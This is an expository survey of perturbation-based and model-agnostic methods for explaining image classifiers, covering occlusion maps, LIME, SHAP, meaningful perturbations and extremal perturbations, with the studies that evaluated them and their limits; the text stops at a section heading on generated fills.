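# Perturbation-based and model-agnostic explanations of image classifiers, 2014 to 2019

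## Occlusion maps and the idea of explaining by removal

Perturbation-based explanation methods test which parts of a picture an image classifier depends on. The user changes, or perturbs, part of the picture, runs the classifier again and measures how much the output changes. Most of these methods hide a region of the image. Researchers developed the best-known ones between 2013 and 2019 for convolutional networks, the type of neural network that then dominated image recognition. The simplest of them, occlusion, is still in use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for microscope images of tissue, describes it as common in prostate cancer research.

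An image classifier is a function from pixels to probabilities. A typical network of 2013 took a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, and returned a probability for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such a network first computes a raw score S_c for each class c. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing exp(S_c) for each class by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

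That list of probabilities doesn't show whether the network predicted "Pomeranian" because of the dog or because of the sofa under it. A saliency map is meant to show this by scoring each pixel or region for its importance to one class. The scores are usually drawn as a heat map.

### Gradients and removals

The quickest way to draw a saliency map is to use the network's internals. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Back-propagation, which also supplies gradients during training, computes all of these derivatives in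 a single backward pass. For a colour image, the map shows each pixel's largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

Occlusion is model-agnostic because it needs only a network's inputs and outputs, whereas gradient maps are white-box methods that require its weights and internal activity. A hospital that rents a classifier over the internet could therefore make an occlusion map of the classifier's answers but not a gradient map. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) sort the early literature by this distinction in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

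Gradients and removal also measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small financial model that predicts future capital from two investments as C = 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit adds more capital in the second investment. But if the investor has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, removing the first lowers the predicted capital by 1,050 and removing the second lowers it by only 100, so most of the capital comes from the first. Both results are correct, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change around the present input, while removal measures the effect of taking a whole feature away. Ancona and colleagues also relate the two by noting that setting one feature to zero changes the output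 by the feature's value times the average derivative between zero and that value.

### Three choices

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing part of an image can only be simulated. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, observe that a large part of the explanation literature consists of ways to do this, and they describe 26 published methods by three design choices.

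Removal methods differ in what they remove and what they put in its place. The unit removed can be a pixel, a square or a superpixel (a connected patch of similar pixels), and the replacement, or fill, can be black, grey, a blur or content from a generative model. Some methods instead average the classifier's output over many possible values of the hidden part. The fill can itself mislead the classifier. For example, a grey square adds edges that were not in the photograph.

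Another choice is which output to measure. Most methods for images track the probability or the raw score of one class. These can disagree because the softmax normalizes over all classes, so the probability of "Pomeranian" can fall when another class's score rises, even if the score for "Pomeranian" stays the same. Other methods measure the model's error, either on one image or over a whole dataset. Measuring it over a dataset explains the model in general rather than its output for a particular image.

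That leaves the summary. An image cut into d regions has 2 to the power d combinations of visible and hidden regions, far too many to show anybody, so each method must condense them into one score per region or into one set of important regions. Occlusion uses the cheapest summary there is. It removes one region at a time from the otherwise complete image:

importance of region p = f(x) − f(x with p hidden)

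Here f is the measured output and x is the image. Removing d regions one at a time takes d runs of the classifier, plus one on the intact image. Covert and colleagues classify occlusion as the method that removes regions individually, fills them with zeros and measures the prediction.

### Zeiler and Fergus's grey square

Occlusion maps of this kind come from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), a preprint that appeared at a computer vision conference the following year. Most of the paper is about a white-box technique for visualising the features inside a network. The occlusion experiment tests whether a classifier finds the object itself or recognises it only by its usual surroundings.

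1. Cover one corner of the image with a grey square.
2. Run the classifier and record the probability of the correct class.
3. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat, row by row, until it has passed over the whole image.
4. Draw the recorded probabilities as a map, each at the position of the square that produced it.

Low values on this map mark the places where covering the image lowered the predicted probability. Later users more often plot the drop in probability, so that high values mark importance. When neighbouring positions of the square overlap, a pixel's value can be the average change over all the squares that covered it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) defines the method this way.

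Occlusion maps are slow to compute compared with gradient maps, which each need one backward pass. A square 29 pixels wide that moves in steps of 3 pixels has 66 positions across a 224-pixel image and 66 down, so one map takes 4,356 runs of the classifier.

Zeiler and Fergus show the result for three photographs. For each photograph, they also map the most probable label and the activity of one feature at every position of the square. They chose the feature in the fifth layer, the last convolutional layer, that responded most strongly to the intact image.

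The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the top label stays "Pomeranian". When the square hides the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" drops sharply and the top label becomes "tennis ball".

In the second photograph, of a car, the strongest feature responds to the text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depends most on the wheel. The published version gives the correct label as "car wheel", so the classifier depends on the wheel as one would hope. The example is more useful for showing that the most active internal feature may not be the one that matters most to the answer. The same is true of the third photograph, of an Afghan hound among several other objects, where the strongest feature picks out faces but the probability is sensitive to the dog.

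Zeiler and Fergus conclude from these examples that the model locates objects within the scene and "is not just using broad scene context". Hiding the object did lower the probability in all three photographs, which is good evidence for those images, but three are too few to support this conclusion well. The ImageNet validation set holds 50,000 images, and the paper doesn't report how often the correct class depended on the object and how often on something else. A classifier that relies on the dog in one photograph may rely on the lawn in another, and the same network had a fifth-layer feature that responded to grass in the background.

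The design also favours the conclusion, because a small square can hide a face completely but not a lawn that fills the frame. Wherever the square sits, most of the grass remains visible. Evidence that is spread out will therefore look unimportant on an occlusion map even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

The preprint contains a second occlusion test, which the published version leaves out. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and hid the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For every dog, they subtracted the network's internal features for the altered image from those for the original and kept only the signs of the differences. They counted how often these signs disagreed between dogs. A low count means that hiding the left eye changes the features in much the same way in every dog. For comparison, they also hid random parts of the dogs.

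| Hidden part | Disagreement, layer 5 | Disagreement, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes are clearly more consistent than random regions. The evidence for the nose is weaker, since its range overlaps with the random one. At layer 7, close to the output, the differences nearly disappear, perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds, as Zeiler and Fergus suggest. The test supports the modest claim that the middle of the network represents eyes as eyes across different dogs. It does not show whether the classifier relies on the object or its context, because it measures internal features and not the probability of any class.

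### Two regions that each suffice

Occlusion has a weakness that more photographs would not fix. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs of the same breed, one in region A and one in region B, and either dog is enough for the classifier to recognize the breed.

| Visible regions | Probability of the class |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Hiding A alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so A receives an importance of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The same is true of B. The occlusion map is therefore blank, although the two regions together account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

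The zero for A is a correct measurement, but it does not show that the classifier does not use A. Occlusion measures a region's contribution when everything else is present, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, stresses that it ignores every other combination. If one starts with both regions hidden, revealing A alone raises the probability by 0.8, and so does revealing B alone. The importance of A has gone from 0 to 0.8 because the summary changed, while the classifier, the image and the fill stayed the same. These new scores are also flawed, since they add up to 1.6 when the total change is only 0.8.

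Gradients can miss important features, just as removing one feature at a time can. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to zero does not change the output, and the gradient is also zero. They call this saturation. It can easily arise in photographs, which often contain redundant evidence such as a dog's two eyes or a car's several wheels. Covert and colleagues note more generally that removing correlated features one by one can give each a score near zero even when they matter a great deal as a group.

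### The size of the square

The size of the square determines whether it hides one piece of evidence or several, and Zeiler and Fergus do not state the size they used. Ancona and colleagues drew maps of one photograph using grey squares of different sizes and found that the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were larger.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) isolated the effect in *SAM* with two artificial images, each showing a tennis ball on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels. One ball was 19 pixels wide and the other 84. They ran occlusion on both with squares of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. For the large ball, the three smallest squares gave blank maps because so much of the ball stayed visible that the probability hardly changed. This is the two-region problem within a single object, since the visible parts of the ball make up for the hidden part.

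For the small ball, the error was the opposite, and the marked area grew with the square until it was far bigger than the ball. A 53-pixel square completely covers a 19-pixel ball from 35 positions along each axis, and the probability drops sharply at each one, so the map shows a block at least 35 pixels wide. A user who does not know the relevant object's size in advance cannot pick the right square size.

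The same sensitivity appears on real photographs. Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet images to compare maps made with a 29-pixel square to maps made with the other four sizes. The maps varied more with the size of the square than maps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method, varied with its main setting. Changing the square from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps looking almost identical, but for ordinary classifiers the error in locating the object still varied by about a tenth of its average.

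In practice, the size of the occluding square is a compromise. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a popular white-box method and used occlusion for comparison, tested squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 to balance sharpness and smoothness. That choice was based on how the map looks and doesn't show how well the map matches what the classifier computes.

If regions A and B lie side by side, a larger square can cover both. The probability then falls to 0.1, which gives the pair a joint importance of 0.8 but does not show how to divide it between them. If the two dogs stand at opposite edges of the photograph, a square that covers both must also hide nearly everything in between, so later methods hide several separate regions at once.

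## LIME and SHAP: fitting a simple model to many altered images

Hiding enough different combinations of regions lets regression separate their contributions. It fits one number to each region so that the numbers for the visible regions add up as closely as possible to the classifier's probability. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) turned this idea into LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works for text and tables as well as images. The fitted sum is a surrogate model that is simple enough to read and only has to imitate the classifier around one input.

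### The LIME algorithm

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels.
2. Grey out a random subset of them.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Give each altered image a weight, which is larger the closer the image is to the original.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of at most K superpixels.
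7. Show the superpixels with positive coefficients.

Let z' be a mask with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one, and let z be the altered image that it produces. The classifier's probability is f(z) and the surrogate's prediction is g(z'). LIME chooses the surrogate that minimizes the weighted loss

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z'))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the altered image and the original x, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Limiting the explanation to K superpixels keeps it short enough for a person to understand. Finding the best K exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select K superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fit those K by least squares.

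"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on Google's Inception network with a photograph of an acoustic guitar, which the network labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" with 0.24. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Each explanation took about 10 minutes.

The published LIME software departs from the paper in some details. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) list its defaults in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. The software fills a hidden superpixel with its mean colour, keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2, draws 1,000 altered images and uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients without setting any to zero. Users then usually look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

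### Huskies and wolves

The best-known test of LIME on images is a study with people. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

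The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong on two of them, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

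| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no control group of students who looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second viewing. Almost half of the students had also thought of snow before seeing LIME's explanations.

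Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger husky and wolf experiment that included a comparison group trained without maps. Participants predicted a biased classifier's answers on new photographs. By the last session, those trained without maps were right 63% of the time, against 78% with occlusion maps and 84% with Grad-CAM. The study did not test LIME, but its result makes it more believable that a map can reveal that a classifier relies on the background. On a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong, none of the six kinds of map did better overall than no map.

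*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested LIME and other methods on a classifier trained on images in which every dog appeared in front of a bamboo forest and every bird in front of the sky. The maps resembled a reference map of the background, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.98. However, planted backgrounds are an easy case because the shortcut is a large region that a superpixel method can mask.

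### How far the surrogate can be trusted

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness directly, but only on text. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews and limited each classifier to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of these words on average. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect, as in the two-region example. The result doesn't transfer easily to photographs, because a photograph with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, whereas a review with a few words missing is still a plausible list of words.

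"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia covers the whole image. And if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. The paper suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered images and showing the user the result.

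Dividing the image into superpixels is another weakness. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes failures on noisy images, partly covered objects and patterns such as zebra stripes, and lets the user draw the regions by hand instead.

Random sampling makes LIME's explanations less stable. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights, but Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found otherwise in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*. They ran LIME 100 times on the same input, using artificial data with eight features, and the three features it selected changed between runs. For some inputs, it mostly picked features that mattered across the whole dataset and missed those that mattered locally. In one such case, sampling ten times closer to the input recovered the locally important features. They also cite earlier work in which LIME coloured the superpixels of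 an image differently from run to run.

Sampling close to the input is hard with photographs. If LIME hides each of 100 superpixels with probability one half, nearly every altered image has about half its superpixels hidden, and a set of 1,000 will rarely include one with fewer than 30 hidden. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, found that this can ruin the explanation. The classifier cannot recognize many photographs when they are half hidden, so the recorded probabilities are all close to zero and the regression has little variation to fit. For a photograph of a hyena, the map grew more uniform as they raised the number of superpixels from 50 to 200. They instead draw a different proportion of visible superpixels for each altered image, from none to all, and adjust the weights to match. On 150 ImageNet photographs, this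 covered the range of probabilities much better and gave more distinct maps. It is also close to the sampling in the original LIME paper, where the number of visible superpixels is random.

The weights matter just as much, as shown by the example with two dogs, where the probability was 0.1 with both regions hidden and 0.9 otherwise. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that if all masks count equally, LIME's score for a region approaches the average output with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. For region A, that is 0.9 − (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. But under the software's default weights, an image with both regions hidden counts only about 0.0003 times as much as the intact one. The only case in which the probability falls therefore barely affects the regression, and both scores drop below 0.001, leaving the map as blank as the occlusion map. If the same two regions are part of an image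 with 100 superpixels, random masks often hide both without hiding everything else, and the scores return to about 0.4, although the classifier responds to the dogs in the same way as before.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a principled way to choose the weights. They start from the form that LIME shares with several other methods, which they call additive feature attribution:

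g(z') = φ₀ + φ₁z'₁ + φ₂z'₂ + … + φ_M z'_M

Each of the M regions has a score φ, and φ₀ is a base value for the case in which everything is hidden. Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the scores add up to the classifier's actual output for the intact input.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero. For photographs this demands nothing, since every region is present in the original.
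- **Consistency:** if the classifier changes so that a region adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, the region's score must not fall.

LIME can violate local accuracy. In the two-region example with equal weights, its base value is 0.3, so the surrogate predicts 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 for the intact image, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

Only one set of scores has all three properties. These are the Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Let v(S) be the output when only the regions in the set S are visible. The score of region i is then

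φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in the output when region i appears, over all orders in which the regions can be revealed.

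Two regions, A and B, can be added in two orders. If A is added first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.8. If A is added after B, it contributes nothing. A's average contribution is therefore 0.4. B's is also 0.4 by the same reasoning, and the two sum to the full rise of 0.8. Occlusion measures only what a region contributes when it is added last, which is zero for both regions, so its map was blank.

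Lundberg and Lee also checked the scores against people's intuitions. In one task, 30 people divided the credit for a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough, when either symptom alone would have produced a score of 5. Each symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and −3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT, the white-box method of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje. This is evidence about what people consider a fair division, but it is weak evidence about whether a map of a photograph is faithful.

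### Kernel SHAP

Computing Shapley values exactly takes 2 to the power M runs of the classifier, over a million for 20 regions. Kernel SHAP estimates them by regression instead. It keeps LIME's squared loss, drops the limit on the number of regions and weights each mask by

π(z') = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of visible regions and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of M. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression then recovers the Shapley values, provided it includes every mask. In practice it uses a sample of them.

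With four regions, a mask that leaves one or three visible has a weight of 0.25, and a mask that leaves two visible has a weight of 0.125. A nearly blank image counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas in LIME the weight keeps falling as more of the image is hidden. The formula gives infinite weight to the blank image and the intact image, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on both. In the two-region example, this fixes the base value at 0.1 and the sum of the scores at 0.8. The two remaining masks, each showing one dog, have equal weight and the same output, so the regression splits the 0.8 evenly between the two regions.

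The choice of weights can change the size of a feature's estimated effect and, for some features, reverse its direction. Lundberg and Lee (2016) showed this in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a forerunner of the SHAP paper, by comparing the two sets of weights on a decision tree with ten features.

### What a hidden region stands for

The Shapley formula takes v(S) as given, but its value depends on the fill. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the visible part. For a photograph, this means averaging the classifier's output over all the ways in which the hidden part could plausibly continue the visible part. That is rarely practical, so they offer two simplifications:

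- **Independent features:** fill the hidden part with values from other inputs, without regard to what is visible.
- **A linear model:** instead of averaging the outputs over many fills, run the classifier once with the average fill.

Neighbouring pixels violate the independence assumption. If the left half of a dog's face is visible, the hidden half is almost certainly the right half of the same face, but independent sampling may put part of a bus there. Deep networks also violate the linearity assumption, because their output for an average image can be far from their average output across images. Using a fill such as LIME's mean colour in effect makes both assumptions.

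The uniqueness result therefore holds only for a given v, and the choice of v is open, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. If another fill gave a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1 with both dogs hidden, each dog's Shapley value would be 0.3 instead of 0.4, and these would be the unique values for that v.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

The SHAP paper has one experiment on images. It uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and repeats a test from Shrikumar and colleagues. For an image of an 8, each method scores every pixel once for the class "8" and once for the class "3". The test then erases the pixels whose scores for "8" most exceed their scores for "3", up to 157 of the 784. If the scores are good, the classifier should now favour "3". The test measures the change in the log-odds between the two classes.

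Lundberg and Lee ran Kernel SHAP and LIME with 50,000 samples each, and modified LIME to treat each pixel as a region. They compared both with an older and a newer version of DeepLIFT on 20 images. They reported the results only in a plot, and concluded that more accurate estimates of the Shapley values do better on the test.

Twenty images of one pair of digits are weak evidence for a general method. The comparison is also uneven, since SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output while DeepLIFT explained the layer before it. Digits are also unusually well suited to removal methods. Their background is black, so erasing a stroke leaves a clean image that could pass for another digit, while no fill leaves a similarly believable image when part of a street photograph is removed.

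### What the scores leave open

Even after v is chosen, a Shapley value is not enough to determine what happens when a particular region is hidden. Three classifiers given the same two regions illustrate this.

| | Either region suffices | Each adds half | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B visible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only A or only B visible | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither visible | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
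| Shapley value of each region | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Drop when A alone is hidden | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The scores are identical, even though hiding A has no effect on one classifier's prediction and destroys another's. Averaging over orders removes this difference from the scores.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about small changes to a feature, which applies to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, but it does cover the usual form of SHAP, which treats features as independent,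 and integrated gradients, a white-box method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly, and decides from the scores alone. The sensitivity of the user's rule is the lowest probability, over all models whose output falls, that the rule detects the fall. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models whose output rises, that the rule correctly reports no fall. The theorem states that

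specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as a flat output and a changing one.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

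A model whose output depends on only one pixel shows why the result holds. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black. Completeness then requires the pixel's score to be f(0.5) − f(0), so if the output is 0.7 at both values, the score is zero. The score is zero whether the output is rising, falling or flat around 0.5, because it depends only on the outputs at 0.5 and at black, and equally on both.

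This is arguably the wrong question for SHAP, which, like occlusion, measures a difference from a baseline and not the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that people do use the scores to answer it, and cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect. The theorem also concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it does not show that SHAP misleads on any particular trained network.

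To address that gap, they trained ten convolutional networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In each of 20 test images, they varied each of 10 pixels by up to 10% of its range. They then checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the change in output, and whether the scores identified the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both tasks.

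Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME also failed on images, although the theorem does not cover them, so completeness and linearity cannot be the whole reason for the failures. The experiments concern single pixels, and their version of LIME added random noise to pixel values and used no superpixels. They are good evidence against reading a map pixel by pixel, but they do not test whether a superpixel over the snow correctly explains "wolf".

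Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To test whether a pixel matters, one can try random values for it and check whether the output ever changes by more than a set amount. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Under their example settings, five queries detect a dependence on one pixel with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A watermark of 10 pixels that can change together takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

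Testing the effect of a whole region can take far fewer runs of the classifier. To test whether the husky classifier needs snow to predict "wolf", a researcher has to choose what to replace the snow with and then run the classifier once on each altered photograph.

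## Meaningful perturbations and RISE: optimised and random masks

Usually nobody knows in advance which region of an image to replace, although snow is an easy guess for the husky classifier. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use an optimiser to find the region. It adjusts a mask step by step until the mask hides as little of the image as possible while changing the classifier's output as much as possible.

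### The deletion and preservation games

The mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 1 stays as it is, a pixel with the value 0 gives way to the fill, and values in between mix the two. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score of class c:

minimize λ × Σ(1 − m) + f_c(x masked by m)

The sum measures how much of the image the mask removes, and λ sets the price of each removed pixel. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score:

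minimize λ × Σm − f_c(x masked by m)

The two games produce different masks for the photograph with two dogs. Hiding only one dog increases the penalty but leaves the probability at 0.9, so the best deletion mask hides both dogs, or nothing if λ is too high. The best preservation mask keeps only one dog, because keeping the second would increase the penalty without raising the probability. If the dogs are the same size, the objective does not determine which one the mask keeps.

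The same happens with real photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch was enough for a confident classification, yet removing that patch did not lower the confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for such patches systematically by dividing each ImageNet validation image into 49 squares and looking for small sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. Ten squares or fewer were enough for about 80% of the images, and some images had several separate regions that were each enough. A preservation mask shows only one of these regions. In a study with 100 participants, people who saw a diagram of the alternatives better predicted the classifier's response to partly hidden photographs than people who saw a single saliency map.

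Fong and Vedaldi call their method model-agnostic, but only its objective is. They minimize the objective by gradient descent, which makes the method white-box, so the hospital that rents its classifier over the internet could not use it. Estimating the gradients from outputs alone would be very slow, because the mask has 28 by 28 adjustable values, and testing each of them at each of the 300 steps would take over 235,000 runs of the classifier.

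### Why the optimiser finds artifacts

An optimised mask can lower the score without hiding the object. Neural networks can react erratically to patterns that never occur in photographs, and a mask with many free values can create such patterns. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp-edged shapes to the sky and left the pole it should have removed.

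In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) saw more artifacts in the deletion game than in the preservation game. They suspect this is because deletion is too easy. Anything that raises the probability of one of the other 999 ImageNet classes can lower that of the correct class, but few accidental patterns will raise the probability of one particular class.

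Fong and Vedaldi use three remedies:

- **Blur as the fill:** a blurred region has fewer sharp contrasts than a grey or noisy one.
- **Coarse, smooth masks:** they enlarge the 28 by 28 mask to the size of the image, blur it and penalize differences between neighbouring values.
- **Jitter:** they shift the image by a few pixels at random, so that the mask cannot depend on an exact alignment with it.

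The full objective for the deletion game is then

minimize λ₁ × Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × Σ|∇m|^β + average over shifts of f_c(shifted x masked by m)

where ∇m is the difference between neighbouring mask values and β, usually 3, controls how heavily large differences count.

These remedies don't guarantee a good mask, because gradient descent can stop at a solution that is better only than its neighbours. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) show masks that highlight a person in a photograph of a yawl and grass in a photograph of an impala. They attribute these masks to poor local solutions. That is plausible, but the mask would also highlight grass if the classifier relied on it.

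### The spoon and the chocolate sauce

One photograph in the ImageNet class "chocolate sauce" shows a jar of sauce and a spoon, and the deletion mask covered the spoon. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by blurring a box around each object by hand. Blurring the spoon lowered the class probability more than blurring the jar did, which is good evidence that the spoon mattered in this photograph. They suggest the reason is that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked at informally.

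They also tested whether the masks are as small as they should be. For each method's saliency map, they drew the tightest box around the highlighted area, blurred the box and measured how far the probability fell. They repeated this at several brightness thresholds and recorded the smallest box that removed 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the score. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. The test favours their method, however, because it optimises the masks to lower the same network's score with the same blur.

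The method did worse at finding objects. The pointing game measures how often a map's highest point lies on a human-annotated object of the class in question. On about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each, the masks scored 37.49%, plain occlusion 44.50%, and always pointing at the centre of the image 27.93%.

Fong and Vedaldi had not expected a strong result, because the smallest decisive region may not lie on the object, as in the spoon example. But the low score partly reflects a real defect, since the method often failed on very small objects. They attribute these failures to the penalties on the mask's size and roughness.

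### Fixing the area

The penalty λ also makes the masks hard to interpret. It sets how much the probability must change to justify adding one pixel to the mask, and it has no natural value. Different values of λ give different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore choose the mask's area in advance. For each area a, given as a fraction of the image, they solve

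m_a = the smooth mask of area a that maximizes f_c(x masked by m)

They do this for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then select the smallest area at which the class score is at least as high as for the intact image. They call the result an extremal perturbation, because no smaller mask should reach that score.

They enforce the area by sorting the mask's values from lowest to highest and comparing the sorted list with a target. For a 10% mask, the target is 90% zeros followed by 10% ones. A heavy penalty on any mismatch keeps the area almost exactly on target and pushes every value towards 0 or 1, so few pixels end up half hidden. The masks are smooth because they consist of overlapping discs with soft edges, so they need no separate penalty on roughness.

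The claim that no smaller mask would do depends on the optimiser having found the best mask of each size, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. Its precision is also limited because only six mask areas are tried. In the example with two dogs, the extremal perturbation still keeps one dog and ignores the other. Covert and colleagues likewise warn that any method that selects a set of regions may pick only one of several correlated features and so mislead the user.

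Fixing the mask's area makes it possible to measure how the class score changes as the area grows. For 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the extremal area. Fong and colleagues also applied masks to the channels of an intermediate layer, each of which holds the responses of one learned feature. In one example, 25 of 528 channels were enough to reach the original score.

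### Generated fills

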